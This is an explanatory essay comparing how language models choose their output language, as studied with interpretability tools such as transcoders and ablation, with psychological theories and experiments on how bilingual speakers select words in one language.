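# How language models select their output language, compared with inhibitory control in bilinguals

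## One meaning, several languages, and two ways to choose

Language selection is the process by which a person who speaks several languages, or a computer program trained on several, produces words in one of them rather than the others. Psychologists have studied it in bilingual people for decades, often by timing them while they name pictures. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have to select a language, because they learn from text in many languages and have to answer in one. Researchers can examine and alter a model's internal computations in far more detail than they can a bilingual speaker's brain activity.

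If you ask someone who knows English and French for the opposite of "small", they have one idea to express, largeness, and two words for it, "large" and "grand". (French also has "large", meaning wide, and English has its own "grand", but here "large" is always the English word and "grand" the French one.) Both words fit the idea equally well, so the choice between them has to depend on the language of the question, the person listening, or an instruction.

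A language model is in the same position when it has to continue "The opposite of small is" or "Le contraire de petit est". Anthropic asked its Claude model for the opposite of "small" in several languages and found the same internal representations of smallness and oppositeness active in each, with the output language determined closer to the output. The comparison with bilinguals therefore has some basis in how the model works.

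The target language is the one a speaker or model should use, and any other language they could have used is a non-target language. People are good at keeping to the target. Roelofs et al. (2016) cite a count of English speech by Dutch speakers in which 771 of about 140,000 words, roughly half a percent, were Dutch. In *Accessing words in speech production*, Levelt (1992) puts normal conversation at 120 to 150 words a minute, which leaves well under a second to select each word. He estimates that an educated adult draws on a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, but warns that this estimate could easily be out by a factor of two.

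### Two languages active at once

Levelt divides word production into two steps. In the first, lexical selection, the speaker retrieves one lemma from the mental vocabulary. A lemma is an entry that specifies a word's meaning and grammar but not its sound. In Levelt's example, the lemma for "swallow" specifies that somebody ingests something, that the word is a transitive verb, and that the one who swallows goes in the subject position. In the second step, phonological encoding, the speaker builds the word's spoken form.

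Even a speaker of only one language has to choose among several candidates at the lemma step. *Semantically Transparent and Opaque Compounds in German Noun-Phrase Production* describes how a German speaker names a picture of a house. The picture activates the concept of a house and some related concepts, and these activate several lemmas. The speaker selects one lemma, along with its grammatical gender (neuter, for "Haus"), and the sounds of "das Haus" become available only after that. In a bilingual, the activated lemmas might also include translations.

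A Dutch speaker could in principle shut Dutch down completely before starting to speak English, and would then not have to choose between the two languages. In 1998 Hermans et al. tested whether this happens by asking native Dutch speakers to name pictures in English while ignoring a word they heard at about the same time.

In *The second language interferes with picture naming in the first language* (2018), Klaus, Lemhöfer and Schriefers describe an experiment in which speakers had to name a picture of a mountain in English, without using the Dutch word "berg". They heard either "berm", Dutch for a roadside verge, or "kaars", Dutch for a candle. Neither word sounds like "mountain", but "berm" begins like "berg". If "berg" had been dormant, the two words should have slowed the speakers equally, but they took longer to say "mountain" after "berm".

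Hermans et al. also ran the test with English distractors, comparing "bench" (which begins like "berg") with "present". The delay appeared again but was weak. It was reliable only in the analysis by participants, and only at one of the four timings tested, when the word and picture were presented simultaneously. With Dutch distractors, the effect was somewhat larger and statistically reliable. Hermans et al. concluded that bilinguals cannot suppress activation from their first language while naming pictures in a foreign one. However, their evidence concerns the early stages of finding a word, and it leaves open whether speakers suppress "berg" a moment later.

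The stronger half of this result may be partly due to the distractors themselves, since hearing Dutch words could activate Dutch. A study by Boukadi and colleagues, summarised by Klaus and colleagues, gives this concern some support. Tunisian speakers of Arabic named pictures in French, and French distractors that resembled the Arabic names had no effect at any of three timings, whereas Arabic distractors did have an effect.

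By contrast, Klaus and colleagues found the effect in the least expected direction, with the weaker language interfering with the stronger. Dutch students named pictures in Dutch while hearing English words. When the picture showed a knife ("mes" in Dutch), hearing "knight", which begins like "knife", slowed them more than hearing "plane". Across all the pictures, the slowdown was 42 milliseconds, on naming times of a little over 700, when the word came slightly before the picture. The experimenters then repeated the study while speaking English to the participants, expecting a larger effect, but the effect disappeared. In a third experiment, with the students addressed in Dutch again and with better-known English words, the slowdown was 39 milliseconds. This fell just short of significance alone but was significant when pooled with the matching part of the first experiment. Each experiment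 had 24 participants, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

The effect can even reverse. *Do Cross-Language Script Differences Enable Bilinguals to Function Selectively* reports that Spanish-English bilinguals named pictures faster when the distractor resembled the picture's name in the other language. This is hard to reconcile with the view that "berg" and "mountain" compete in the Dutch experiment. It is still consistent with the weaker claim that "berg" is active, because an inactive word could neither delay the answer nor speed it up. Samuel (2016), in *Do bilinguals inhibit one language to speak another?*, reviews a wider set of studies and likewise finds a great deal of support for the view that both languages are active, but doubts that they compete.

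So bilinguals do have a selection problem, at least some of the time. How active the other language becomes seems to depend on the situation.

### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has no lemmas. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a score for every token that could come next.

To do this, it turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed their methods on a small model with 18 layers. Each layer reads the vector at each position in the text and adds to it, so the vector becomes a running total. The additions come from attention heads and feed-forward layers. Attention heads move information between positions. At the end of "Le contraire de petit est", for example, a head can bring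 in the information that the earlier words were French. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time and consist of neurons, units that are more or less active depending on what the vector contains.

A few neurons respond to roughly one thing, but most respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore often look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, a particular pattern across many neurons, that tends to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as "this text is in French". Two related tools find features. A sparse autoencoder learns to express a model's activations as the sum of a few features from a very large set. A transcoder also uses a few features at a time, but it learns to reproduce a feed-forward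 layer's output from the layer's input. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, and only about a hundred of those features are active at any one token.

These tools are approximations. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layers of the 18-layer model with their best transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. Researchers therefore need to check explanations based on features against the original model.

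After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again. Nothing forces the language to stay the same from one token to the next, except that the text so far is itself evidence about what should follow.

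Researchers test what a component does by interfering with it, and three methods come up constantly.

- Ablation means switching a component off, by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the model stops producing French when a certain neuron is off, French output depended on that neuron in some way.
- Activation patching means copying an internal activation from one run into another. One could take the vector at the last position of "Le contraire de petit est", halfway up the layers, and paste it into the same place in the run on "The opposite of small is". If the English sentence now continues with "grand", the pasted vector carried the language.
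- Steering means changing activations while the model generates, in order to change what it produces. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports changing a model's output language by intervening on a small set of features.

All three can show that a component matters for the choice of language. Further work is needed to show how the component influences that choice, which is what the theories disagree about.

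### Suppression and routing

Suppression selects a word by lowering the activity of non-target words that are already available. On this view, someone who needs the French word has both "large" and "grand" active, and lowers the activity of "large" until "grand" is selected. Psychologists call this inhibition, and it is central to the best-known theory of bilingual speech, David Green's inhibitory control model. *The Relationship between Language Control, Semantic Control and Nonverbal Control* (Gray, 2020) summarises the model as one in which lemmas carry a tag for their language and the speaker suppresses those with the wrong tag.

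Routing selects a word by passing a meaning to the target language's output pathway, without suppressing words in other languages. For example, passing the concept of largeness to the French pathway produces "grand" without suppressing the English word "large".

Research on human bilinguals contains a similar contrast. Roelofs et al. point out that, among theorists who think words from both languages compete, some think the speaker boosts the words of the target language and others think the speaker inhibits the rest. Boosting is not quite routing, since "large" might be highly active and still be overtaken by the target word. But it belongs with routing in this contrast, because it doesn't lower the activation of "large".

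A speaker might also suppress either a whole language at once or only the competing word. *On the Need for Theoretically Guided Approaches to Possible Bilingual Advantages* discusses this difference and identifies a difficulty with word-by-word suppression. It suits a laboratory task in which people switch languages at random from one picture to the next, but in ordinary talk people plan more than one word at a time, so a speaker would have to apply the inhibition repeatedly. In a model, likewise, something could lower the score of "large" alone, or an internal signal for French could lower the scores of all English tokens together.

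Many models have a default language, often English, which they produce when nothing in the context or in their internal state favours another. Such a model could produce French either by suppressing the default or by activating French more strongly, so having a default does not by itself imply suppression.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has read the French sentence, nothing has yet determined the output language, and three tokens are candidates to come next. "Large" has a logit of 6, "grand" has 5, and a line break, which belongs to no language, has 4. The English word has the highest logit, as it would in a model that defaults to English. The exponentials are about 403, 148 and 55, which sum to 606, so the softmax gives "large" a probability of 0.67, "grand" 0.24 and the line break 0.09.

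The model could select French either by adding 3 to the logit of "grand" or by subtracting 3 from the logit of "large".

| | "large" | "grand" | line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (logits 6, 5, 4) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Add 3 to "grand" (6, 8, 4) | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Subtract 3 from "large" (3, 5, 4) | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Both operations make the French word more likely than the English one, and by the same ratio. The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, which is 2 in both cases, so "grand" is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as "large". If the vocabulary contained only these two words, both operations would give "grand" a probability of 0.88 and "large" a probability of 0.12, and no measurement of the output could distinguish the two operations.

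The two methods have opposite effects on the line break. Raising "grand" takes probability from all the other tokens in proportion, so the line break falls to 0.02, and "large" remains 7.4 times as likely as the line break, as it was at the start. Lowering "large" spreads the probability it loses over the remaining tokens in proportion, so the line break rises to 0.24, and "grand" remains 2.7 times as likely as the line break, also as at the start. Suppressing the wrong word does not specifically favor the right one, and in this example nearly a quarter of the probability ends up on a token that is not an answer.

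A researcher can use the same arithmetic to interpret an ablation. Suppose a component had been adding 3 to the logit of "grand". Switching it off returns the logits to 6, 5 and 4, so "large" becomes more likely than "grand" again, and the probability of the line break rises from 0.02 to 0.09. If the component had instead been subtracting 3 from the logit of "large", switching it off would produce the same final state, but the probability of the line break would fall from 0.24 to 0.09. The return to English shows that the component matters, but the researcher also needs the change in the line break's probability to tell whether the component was boosting "grand" or suppressing "large".

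A fall in the logit of "large" does not on its own show that the word became less likely, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding a constant *c* to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(*c*), which cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The logits 3, 5 and 4 therefore give the same probabilities as 6, 8 and 7. Subtracting 3 from the logit of "large" has the same effect on the output as adding 3 to every other logit, and a component that subtracts 3 from every logit does not change the output.

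"Lowered" therefore has to mean lowered relative to something, and tokens that belong to no language, such as digits and line breaks, are the natural choice. A word from a third language wouldn't work, because if selecting French means suppressing every non-target language, German "groß" goes down along with English "large", and "large" would seem not to have moved relative to "groß". Even language-neutral tokens aren't perfectly neutral, since some are more likely after one language than another, so it is safer to use many of them than one.

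### Suppression before the output

All this assumes that selection happens in the logits, but it could happen earlier. Suppose that a feature for largeness in the middle layers feeds two later features, one that promotes "large" and one that promotes "grand". A feature for French text might have a negative connection to the one that promotes "large". That feature would then stay inactive, "large" would never reach its score of 6, and the logits would look the same as if the meaning had been routed only to the French word. A low score for the English word is therefore compatible with both theories, which differ in whether anything suppressed the word.

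Ameisen and colleagues offer a way to look for this. Their method draws a graph of the features that are active on a given prompt and of how each affects the others. The effect of feature *s* on feature *t* is

*A*ₛ→ₜ = *a*ₛ*w*ₛ→ₜ,

the activity of *s* multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. The total input to *t* is the sum of all such effects. If the French feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of −1.5 onto the feature for "large", it takes 3 away from that feature's input, and the minus sign is direct evidence of suppression. Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by disturbing features in the original model. The results mostly agreed in kind with what the graphs predicted, with some deviations.

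The method has two blind spots. It holds the attention patterns fixed, so it can trace what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position, and it would miss a model selecting its language by directing attention. The graph also includes only active features, and a feature is inactive when its input falls below a threshold. If the French feature completely suppresses the feature for "large", both the suppressed feature and the negative connection to it disappear from the graph, whereas partial suppression would still be visible. To detect complete suppression, a researcher has to know from another prompt that the feature for "large" exists, then turn the French feature down and see whether the "large" feature becomes active again. The result still needs careful interpretation, because a model that defaults to English may start producing English once the evidence for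 French is gone, even if nothing was being suppressed.

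## Bilinguals suppress the language they are not using

David Green set out his inhibitory control model in *Mental control of the bilingual lexico-semantic system* (1998), developing a model he had published in 1986. Most theories at the time described how bilinguals store words and meanings. In *Not by words alone* (1998), a commentary on Green's paper, psychologists at Pennsylvania State University agreed with him that these theories lacked a mechanism that would let the speaker act. A Spanish-English bilingual who sees the word "dog" can read it aloud, translate it, or judge whether it is a real word, and something has to determine which of these happens. Green treated speaking a language as an action, which people control in the same way as their other actions.

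### One naming trial

Suppose a native Spanish speaker whose English is weaker sees a picture of a dog in a blue frame, and blue means "answer in English". Samuel explains the model with the same two words, "dog" and "perro". The trial goes roughly like this:

1. The speaker has a goal, which is to say the English word for the thing in the picture.
2. The conceptualiser, which prepares the message, generates the concept of a dog and passes it on to the speaker's store of words and meanings.
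3. The supervisory attentional system, a general controller of actions, raises the activation of the schema for speaking English relative to the schema for speaking Spanish. The two schemas compete, and the English one wins.
4. The concept activates the lemmas "dog" and "perro". Since Spanish is the stronger language, "perro" may well be the more active of the two.
5. The English schema inhibits active lemmas with a Spanish tag, and the more active the lemma, the more strongly the schema inhibits it.
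6. "Dog" is now the most active lemma, so the speaker retrieves its sounds and says it.

A schema here is a routine for carrying out a task, such as naming things in English or translating from English into Spanish. Green took the supervisory system from Norman and Shallice's 1986 general theory of how people control their actions. Another commentary, *Mental control and language selection* (1998), identifies this general attentional mechanism as Green's addition to his earlier model. By adding it, Green committed himself to the view that language control draws on processes people also use outside language.

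The inhibition in step 5 is reactive, meaning it begins only once a non-target lemma has become active. The model therefore requires words from both languages to be active, which fits the experiment by Hermans et al., in which "berg" seemed to be active while Dutch speakers were looking for the word "mountain".

Several commentators doubted parts of this mechanism, and Green grouped their concerns under three headings in his reply, *Schemas, tags and inhibition* (1998). Some asked how schemas exert control. Others asked whether language tags are psychologically real, and how a tag relates to a language node, a single unit connected to all the words of one language. Carr, de Groot and Roelofs questioned whether inhibition is the general means of selecting a lemma.

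This last doubt is the most serious. A speaker who means "dog" also has to avoid "puppy", which has the same English tag, so inhibition by tag can't fully explain word selection. Some other process has to choose between "dog" and "puppy", and that process might be able to reject "perro" as well. Green's best available answer is that "perro" fits the concept as well as "dog" does and is the stronger word for this speaker, so a process that picks the best or most active match would often pick a word from the wrong language.

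That answer depends on where the intended language enters the process. Green admitted in his reply that he had given only a cursory account of how thoughts are mapped into language. A later restatement, *Language control in bilinguals* (Green and Abutalebi, 2013), holds that the conceptual representation itself specifies the intended language, which raises the activation of the right schema. But if the message already specifies English, it might favour "dog" directly, and less inhibition would be needed.

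Green and Abutalebi also leave open how the suppression works. The control process might inhibit "perro" directly, or "dog" and "perro" might inhibit each other, so that boosting "dog" pushes "perro" down indirectly. The second mechanism still counts as suppression because the activity of "perro" falls. By contrast, adding 3 to the logit of "grand" makes "large" less probable but leaves the logit of "large" unchanged.

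### Why returning to the stronger language should cost more

The model's best-known prediction follows from the rule that stronger competitors receive more inhibition. In a made-up example, the Spanish speaker's Spanish lemmas reach an activation of 8, the English lemmas reach 5, and a schema removes three quarters of any competitor's activation. Naming the dog in English then removes 6 units from Spanish, while naming it in Spanish removes only 3.75 from English.

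Suppose that some inhibition lasts into the next trial and that overcoming it takes time. A speaker who returns to Spanish has up to 6 units to recover, and one who returns to English has up to 3.75. A speaker who stays in the same language has nothing to recover. The switch cost, which is the extra time that switch trials take compared with stay trials, should therefore be larger for Spanish, the language the speaker knows better. If both languages reached 8, the two switch costs would be equal.

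This prediction is surprising because one might expect people to switch back to their stronger language easily. Meuter and Allport (1999), in *Bilingual Language Switching in Naming*, tested it by having bilinguals name numerals in their first or second language, in an order the participants could not fully predict. As Filippi, Karaminis and Thomas (2013) describe in *Language switching in bilingual production*, the participants spoke various European languages with different degrees of proficiency. They saw the digits 1 to 9 one at a time, each inside a rectangle whose colour showed which language to use, for example blue for English and red for French.

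Switching slowed people in both directions, but more when they returned to their dominant language. On switch trials, they were slower in their dominant language than in their weaker one. This is a stronger result than an unequal slowdown. Someone who is normally 40 milliseconds faster in Spanish than in English will be slower in Spanish on switch trials only if switching into Spanish slows them by over 40 milliseconds more than switching into English does.

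Meuter and Allport also divided their participants by how much faster they named digits in the first language than in the second, with an average gap of 90 milliseconds in one group and 15 in the other. The group with the larger gap had more unequal switch costs, as the model requires. For the more balanced group, Filippi and colleagues report a smaller asymmetry, while Shen (2023), in *Investigating the modulation of active preparation and passive dissipation on inhibitory control*, reports none. Filippi and colleagues call the division arbitrary, so it is better to treat it as a rough comparison than as a measure of how the asymmetry changes with proficiency.

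The study is good evidence for lingering suppression partly because Meuter and Allport predicted the result. Shen traces their reasoning to task-set inertia, the idea from research on task switching that settings from one task persist into the next. People have to suppress an easier task to do a harder one, and are then slow to restart the easier one. A switch cost alone would have been much weaker evidence, since reading a new cue and updating a goal also take time. Those processes don't obviously take longer when the goal is to speak one's better language.

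However, Filippi and colleagues point out that the derivation tacitly assumes removing inhibition takes time but applying it doesn't. In the example, switching into Spanish means removing 6 units of inhibition from Spanish and applying 3.75 to English, while switching into English means removing 3.75 from English and applying 6 to Spanish. If applying a unit takes as long as removing one, both directions take 9.75 units of work and the asymmetry disappears.

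One possible reply is that a schema applies inhibition quickly but the inhibition wears off slowly. Another is that every English trial requires some inhibition of Spanish, even when the previous trial was also in English, so the time spent applying it cancels out when researchers subtract response times on stay trials from those on switch trials. The second reply is weaker, because if Spanish is still suppressed from the previous trial, a stay trial should need less new inhibition. So the prediction needs an assumption about timing as well as the claim that stronger words receive more inhibition.

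Filippi and colleagues also tested 20 Italian speakers living in Britain, who had started learning English at the age of 10 on average. The participants read words aloud, in Italian on a blue background and in English on a red one. Switching slowed them more when they returned to Italian, as in the digit study. It also slowed them more on words spelled the same in both languages, such as "idea" or "cane" (Italian for dog), than on words that exist in only one. Filippi and colleagues attribute this to competition between the two readings, which fits the claim that more active competitors need more inhibition. But some of the extra delay might come from relying on the background colour, which readers need for "cane" but not for a word that exists in only one language.

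### Whole languages and single words

Inhibiting lemmas one at a time doesn't easily explain why speakers are generally slower when they return to Spanish. When a speaker names a dog in English, "perro" becomes active and the English schema inhibits it. "Mesa", the Spanish for table, has hardly been active, so it should receive hardly any inhibition and be ready to use if the speaker next has to name a table in Spanish.

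Meuter and Allport concluded that their participants had suppressed the dominant language's entire vocabulary. In Green's model, suppressing the schema for Spanish could do this by making every Spanish word harder to produce. However, the experiment used only nine digits, so participants would often have named the same digit in the other language a few trials earlier. Inhibition of single words could therefore have added to the delay when they switched languages.

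Zhu and Sowman (2020), in *Whole-Language and Item-Specific Inhibition in Bilingual Language Switching*, explain how to separate the two kinds of inhibition. Whole-language inhibition should slow a speaker who has just named anything in the other language, while item-specific inhibition should slow a speaker who has named the same thing in the other language. In their task, participants always named half of the pictures in the same language and switched between languages for the other half. Comparing switch trials with stay trials measures whole-language inhibition, and comparing the two sets of pictures measures item-specific inhibition.

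Earlier studies offer mixed evidence on whether bilinguals inhibit particular words or a whole language. Van Assche and colleagues asked bilinguals to produce words beginning with particular letters, first in one language and then in the other. Both Dutch-English and Mandarin-English speakers had trouble in their dominant language with letters they had already used in the weaker one, which suggests inhibition of particular words. Only the Mandarin-English speakers also had trouble with new letters. Philipp and Koch had people switch among three languages and measured how much harder it was to return to a language they had recently left. The difficulty was about the same whether the items were repeated or new, so the inhibition seemed to apply to the whole language.

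De Groot has argued that item-specific control could in principle keep out every non-target word, making whole-language control redundant. Whole-language control might still save effort, for example when a speaker expects to use English for an hour and suppresses Spanish throughout. The results from the two groups in Van Assche's study fit the idea that whole-language inhibition is an optional strategy, though they don't show why only one group used it.

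### Acting in advance

A speaker sets up proactive control before any particular competitor becomes active. Suppressing Spanish for an hour would be an example. Reactive control responds to a competitor that is already active. Liu, Chaouch-Orozco and Sperlich (2026), in *Differential adaptation of bilingual language control to cognitive load*, find both in Green's model, in which speakers can suppress a competing schema in advance and inhibit a competing lemma when a picture activates it.

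Psychologists usually treat switch costs as a sign of reactive control, especially when the costs differ between the two languages, and reversed language dominance as a sign of proactive control. In reversed dominance, people who have to mix their languages respond more slowly in their stronger language than in their weaker one, even on stay trials. If a speaker suppresses the stronger language throughout a mixed block, every answer in that language should be slower, whatever the previous trial was.

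Many studies find reversed dominance together with equal switch costs. Gollan and Ferreira, whose work Samuel describes, found both when Spanish-English bilinguals named pictures. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of control compensate for each other. A speaker who is already suppressing the stronger language needs less extra inhibition on individual trials, so the asymmetry in switch costs shrinks.

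Proactive inhibition is a reasonable explanation for a puzzling pattern, but adding it makes the model harder to refute. Unequal switch costs count as evidence of reactive inhibition, while equal switch costs with slower responses in the dominant language count as evidence of proactive inhibition. The clearest evidence against the model would be unbalanced bilinguals who show neither pattern when mixing their languages on cue. Reversed dominance, in which responses are slower in the dominant language, could also occur because speakers boost the weaker language instead of suppressing the stronger one. Liu and colleagues consider inhibition the leading explanation, partly because it is unclear how far people can boost their weaker language at will.

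In their own experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 78 proficient Chinese-English bilinguals to name pictures, sometimes while also listening for a particular tone, which left them less attention to spare. When a cue dictated the language, they found that the extra task shifted participants towards proactive control. Participants held Chinese down more generally, which protected their access to English. If suppression takes effort, one might have expected the extra task to weaken it instead. When participants could choose, they used English if the English word came quickly and otherwise fell back on Chinese. The same people thus appeared to control their languages differently depending on whether someone else had chosen the language.

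### The adaptive control hypothesis

Green and Abutalebi had already made this kind of variation central to the theory in 2013. In their adaptive control hypothesis, a speaker's control processes adapt, through repeated use, to how the people around them use their languages. Green and Abutalebi consider three patterns of conversation.

| Pattern | How people talk | Relation between the language schemas | Main demand on the speaker |
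|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language | One language at work, say, and the other at home | Competitive | Keeping the other language out for long periods |
| Dual-language | Both languages in one setting, usually with different people | Competitive | Keeping one language out while staying ready to switch |
| Dense code-switching | Both languages within a single sentence | Cooperative | Fitting words from one language into the grammar of the other |

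In the dense code-switching pattern, speakers may have little reason to suppress either language strongly. Green and Abutalebi give the example of French-Alsatian speakers who say "choisieren", the French verb "choisir" with a German ending, instead of switching to the German "wählen". They call this opportunistic planning because the speaker uses whatever is most readily available. It is one of eight control processes they distinguish. They expect the dual-language pattern to place the highest demand on three of the others: maintaining a goal, monitoring for conflict and suppressing interference.

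The dual-language pattern is demanding because suppressing one language can make it harder to respond when that language is needed. Green and Abutalebi imagine Farsi speakers in Iran speaking English with a visitor. Suppressing Farsi helps them until a colleague arrives who speaks Farsi but no English. The more firmly they have settled into English, the less responsive they may be to the colleague. People who regularly face such situations should develop a well-practised sequence in which they notice the cue, stop speaking the current language, disengage from it and engage the other.

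Green and Abutalebi propose that social consequences drive the adaptation. Someone who keeps slipping into their native language at work makes conversation harder for others and may put their job at risk. In a community that mixes languages freely, a person who refuses to mix makes conversation harder, because the others then have to avoid mixing too. Most people will have some experience of more than one pattern. In a survey of Spanish-Catalan students that Green and Abutalebi cite, two thirds used both languages at university, but two thirds used only one at home.

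The hypothesis limits what a digit-naming experiment can show about ordinary speech. Green and Abutalebi expect dense code-switchers to have no switch cost when they can mix their languages freely, and to become less fluent when a cue restricts them to one language. They also expect even practised switchers to have a switch cost when a cue tells them which language to use for a picture, because the cue makes the schemas compete. Meuter and Allport's participants were given a language cue on every trial.

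Switch costs and reversed dominance often shrink or vanish when people choose which language to use, and Liu and colleagues count this in favour of the hypothesis. The finding supports the idea that control depends on the situation, but it is weaker evidence that a community's habits change its members' control processes, because anyone might relax control when either language will do. Green and Abutalebi recognise that all speakers adjust to the demands of an experiment during it, so they propose looking at how soon speakers adjust. People whose daily conversations resemble the task should reach the right control state earlier than others, and under ideal conditions from the first trial.

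## Bilinguals select words without suppressing the other language

Two words with the same meaning should be about equally active in a bilingual's mind, which Finkbeiner, Gollan and Caramazza call the hard problem in *Lexical access in bilingual speakers*. Green's model is one answer, but Costa, Colomé and Caramazza (2000) point out in *Lexical Access in Speech Production* that inhibition adds a new principle to the theory of speech. In the usual accounts of monolingual speakers, a person says "dog" rather than "cat" because "dog" is more active, without having to inhibit "cat". Several psychologists have therefore tried to explain how bilinguals select words in the right language without inhibition.

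### Considering only one language

Costa and his co-workers proposed language-specific selection. A picture of a dog activates "dog" and "cat" in English and "perro" and "gato" in Spanish, much as in Green's model. But when the speaker intends to use English, the selection process compares only the English words and takes the most active one, even if a Spanish word such as "perro" is more active.

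In the earlier example, where a model continues "Le contraire de petit est", this would mean running the softmax over French and language-neutral tokens only. "Large" would keep its logit of 6 but would no longer be a candidate, so "grand" would get a probability of 0.73 and the line break 0.27. Pushing the logit of "large" down without limit would give the same probabilities. A researcher therefore couldn't tell from the output whether the model had ignored the English word or suppressed it completely, and would have to check whether "large" is still active inside the model. Language-specific selection is a form of routing, because only target-language words can reach the output and nothing lowers the activity of the others. The routing happens late, after the meaning has activated both the French and the English word.

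The main evidence comes from people who name pictures while ignoring a printed word. A Spanish-English bilingual who has to say "dog" is slower when the printed word is "gato" (cat) than when it is "coche" (car). Costa and colleagues argue that this delay need not come from competition between Spanish and English. "Gato" activates the idea of a cat, which activates the English word "cat", and "cat" rather than "gato" might compete with "dog".

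A better test is to print the translation of the picture's name, such as "perro" on a picture of a dog. If Spanish words compete for selection, "perro" should slow naming a lot, because both the picture and the print activate it. If only English words compete, "perro" should speed naming, because it activates the idea of a dog and so further activates "dog". Costa and colleagues found that Spanish-Catalan and Spanish-English bilinguals named pictures faster with the translation than with an unrelated word, whether they were speaking their dominant language or the other one.

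The result fits poorly with Green's model but doesn't refute it. "Perro" might compete with "dog" but support it even more through their shared meaning. Costa and colleagues concede that very strong inhibition would produce the same result, since a completely suppressed "perro" could not compete either. They suggest looking at sounds to separate the two theories, because a completely suppressed word should not activate its sounds. Samuel describes a study by Christoffels, Firk and Schiller in which German-Dutch bilinguals named pictures faster when the two languages had similar words for them (as with "guitar" and "guitarra" in English and Spanish). The word in the other language seems to have contributed its sounds, which counts against complete suppression but not partial suppression.

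Language-specific selection also has to explain why the Dutch speakers were slower to say "mountain" after hearing "berm". Costa and colleagues suggest that the delay arose after the speakers selected the English word. "Berm" and "berg" share the sounds *b*, *e* and *r*, and these highly active sounds might interfere when the speaker assembles "mountain".

Hermans also raised an objection about timing. If "gato" interferes only through its English translation, its effect should follow a different time course from that of "cat", but Hermans found the two time courses similar. Costa, La Heij and Navarrete (2006) reply in *The dynamics of bilingual lexical access* that they were not so similar. When the word appeared 300 milliseconds before the picture, a word in the same language slowed naming by 44 milliseconds and a word in the other language by 17. The same-language effect peaked at that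 interval, while the cross-language effect peaked when the word appeared only 150 milliseconds early. It is doubtful that this difference helps Costa's side, because translating a word takes time and one would expect the cross-language effect to need a longer head start.

### Mixing strong and weak languages

In Green's model, switch costs should be unequal whenever one language is much stronger than the other. *Lexical access in bilingual speech production* (Costa and Santesteban, 2004) tested this with people at different levels of proficiency. Costa, Santesteban and Ivanova (2006) continued the work, in part to see whether the similarity of the languages mattered. Spanish and Catalan are closely related, so they also tested Spanish with Basque, which is not similar to Spanish (study summarized in Shelly, 2007). In all of these experiments, people named pictures and could not predict when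 they would have to switch. *Asymmetric Switch Costs in Numeral Naming and Number Word Reading* (Reynolds, Schlöffel and Peressotti, 2016) lists the outcome of each.

| Study | Speakers | Languages mixed | Switch costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Spanish learners of Catalan, Korean learners of Spanish | First and second | Larger into the first |
| 2004 | Highly proficient Spanish-Catalan bilinguals | First and second | Equal |
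| 2004 | Highly proficient Spanish-Catalan bilinguals | First and third (English) | Equal |
| 2006 | Highly proficient bilinguals | First and second | Equal |
| 2006 | Highly proficient bilinguals | Second and third | Equal |
| 2006 | Highly proficient bilinguals | Third and fourth | Unequal |
| 2006 | Highly proficient bilinguals | First and a new one | Unequal |

Green's inhibitory control model can explain equal switch costs between two equally strong languages. In *Behavioral and oscillatory signatures of switch costs in highly proficient bilinguals*, Timofeeva, Quiñones and colleagues (2023) again found equal costs in Spanish-Basque speakers, which fits theories with or without suppression. Their result for English is harder for Green's model to explain. The speakers' English was much weaker than their first language, yet the cost of switching back to the first language was no larger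 than the cost of switching into English.

Costa and Santesteban concluded that learners inhibit their stronger language, while people who have become highly proficient in two languages can use language-specific selection, even when the task involves a weak third language. They therefore still attribute learners' unequal switch costs to inhibition, but deny that everyone relies on it.

Defenders of inhibition can point to another result from the same experiments: the highly proficient speakers named pictures more slowly in their first language than in their second or third. Proactive inhibition of the first language could explain both this reversed language dominance and the equal switch costs. Costa and Santesteban considered that the speakers might instead have been giving the weaker language a head start.

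The 2006 results make the division between learners and proficient speakers harder to maintain, since highly proficient speakers also had unequal costs with a fourth or new language. The 2006 paper's title accordingly describes both mechanisms as functional. Relative strength can't explain the whole pattern either, because the gap between a first and a third language should be at least as large as the gap between a third and a fourth. In each unequal case, one of the languages was barely established. One after-the-fact explanation is that language-specific selection may need a reasonably well-practised vocabulary.

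Results from other laboratories also only partly fit the theory. Reynolds and colleagues list twelve naming comparisons between the first and second languages of less balanced speakers, four of which found equal switching costs. They also list a study by Martin and colleagues in which highly proficient speakers had unequal costs in two of three comparisons.

### Putting the language into the message

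Wido La Heij, a psychologist at Leiden, proposed that speakers choose a language before they find any words. On this account, usually called concept selection, the message they prepare first contains a language cue as well as a meaning. A speaker who wants to name a dog in English prepares something like "dog, in English, informal". "Dog" matches all of this and "perro" only part of it, so "dog" receives more activation and is selected in the usual way.

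Mubarik, in *Effects of Age of Acquisition on the Locus of Language Selection*, compares choosing a language to choosing a register. An Urdu speaker talks differently to a doctor than to a close friend, and the difference is part of what they intend to say. Most people would not suppose that the speaker has to suppress their entire informal vocabulary to talk to the doctor.

This is the clearest case of routing among the theories of bilingual speech. In its graded form, "perro" receives some activation and "dog" receives more. Costa and colleagues also discuss a stricter form, in which the meaning activates only words of the intended language. A bilingual would then select words as a monolingual does, with no need for special control over words. They note that this is possible in speaking because the choice of language depends entirely on the speaker's intention, whereas a reader has to process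 whatever words are on the page.

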